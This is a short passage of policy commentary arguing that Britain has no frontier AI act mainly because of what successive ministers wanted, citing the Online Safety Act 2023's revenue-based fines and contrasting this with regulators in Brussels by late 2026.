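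Britain's own record suggests that the location of companies isn't decisive. The Online Safety Act 2023, which ministers wanted and Parliament passed, lets a regulator fine social media companies, most of them American, up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. So British institutions don't prevent strict technology laws, and Britain lacks a frontier AI act mainly because of what successive ministers wanted. But its institutions give those few people's preferences great weight. In Brussels, by late 2026, an official who wanted to question OpenAI no longer needed a minister's support.
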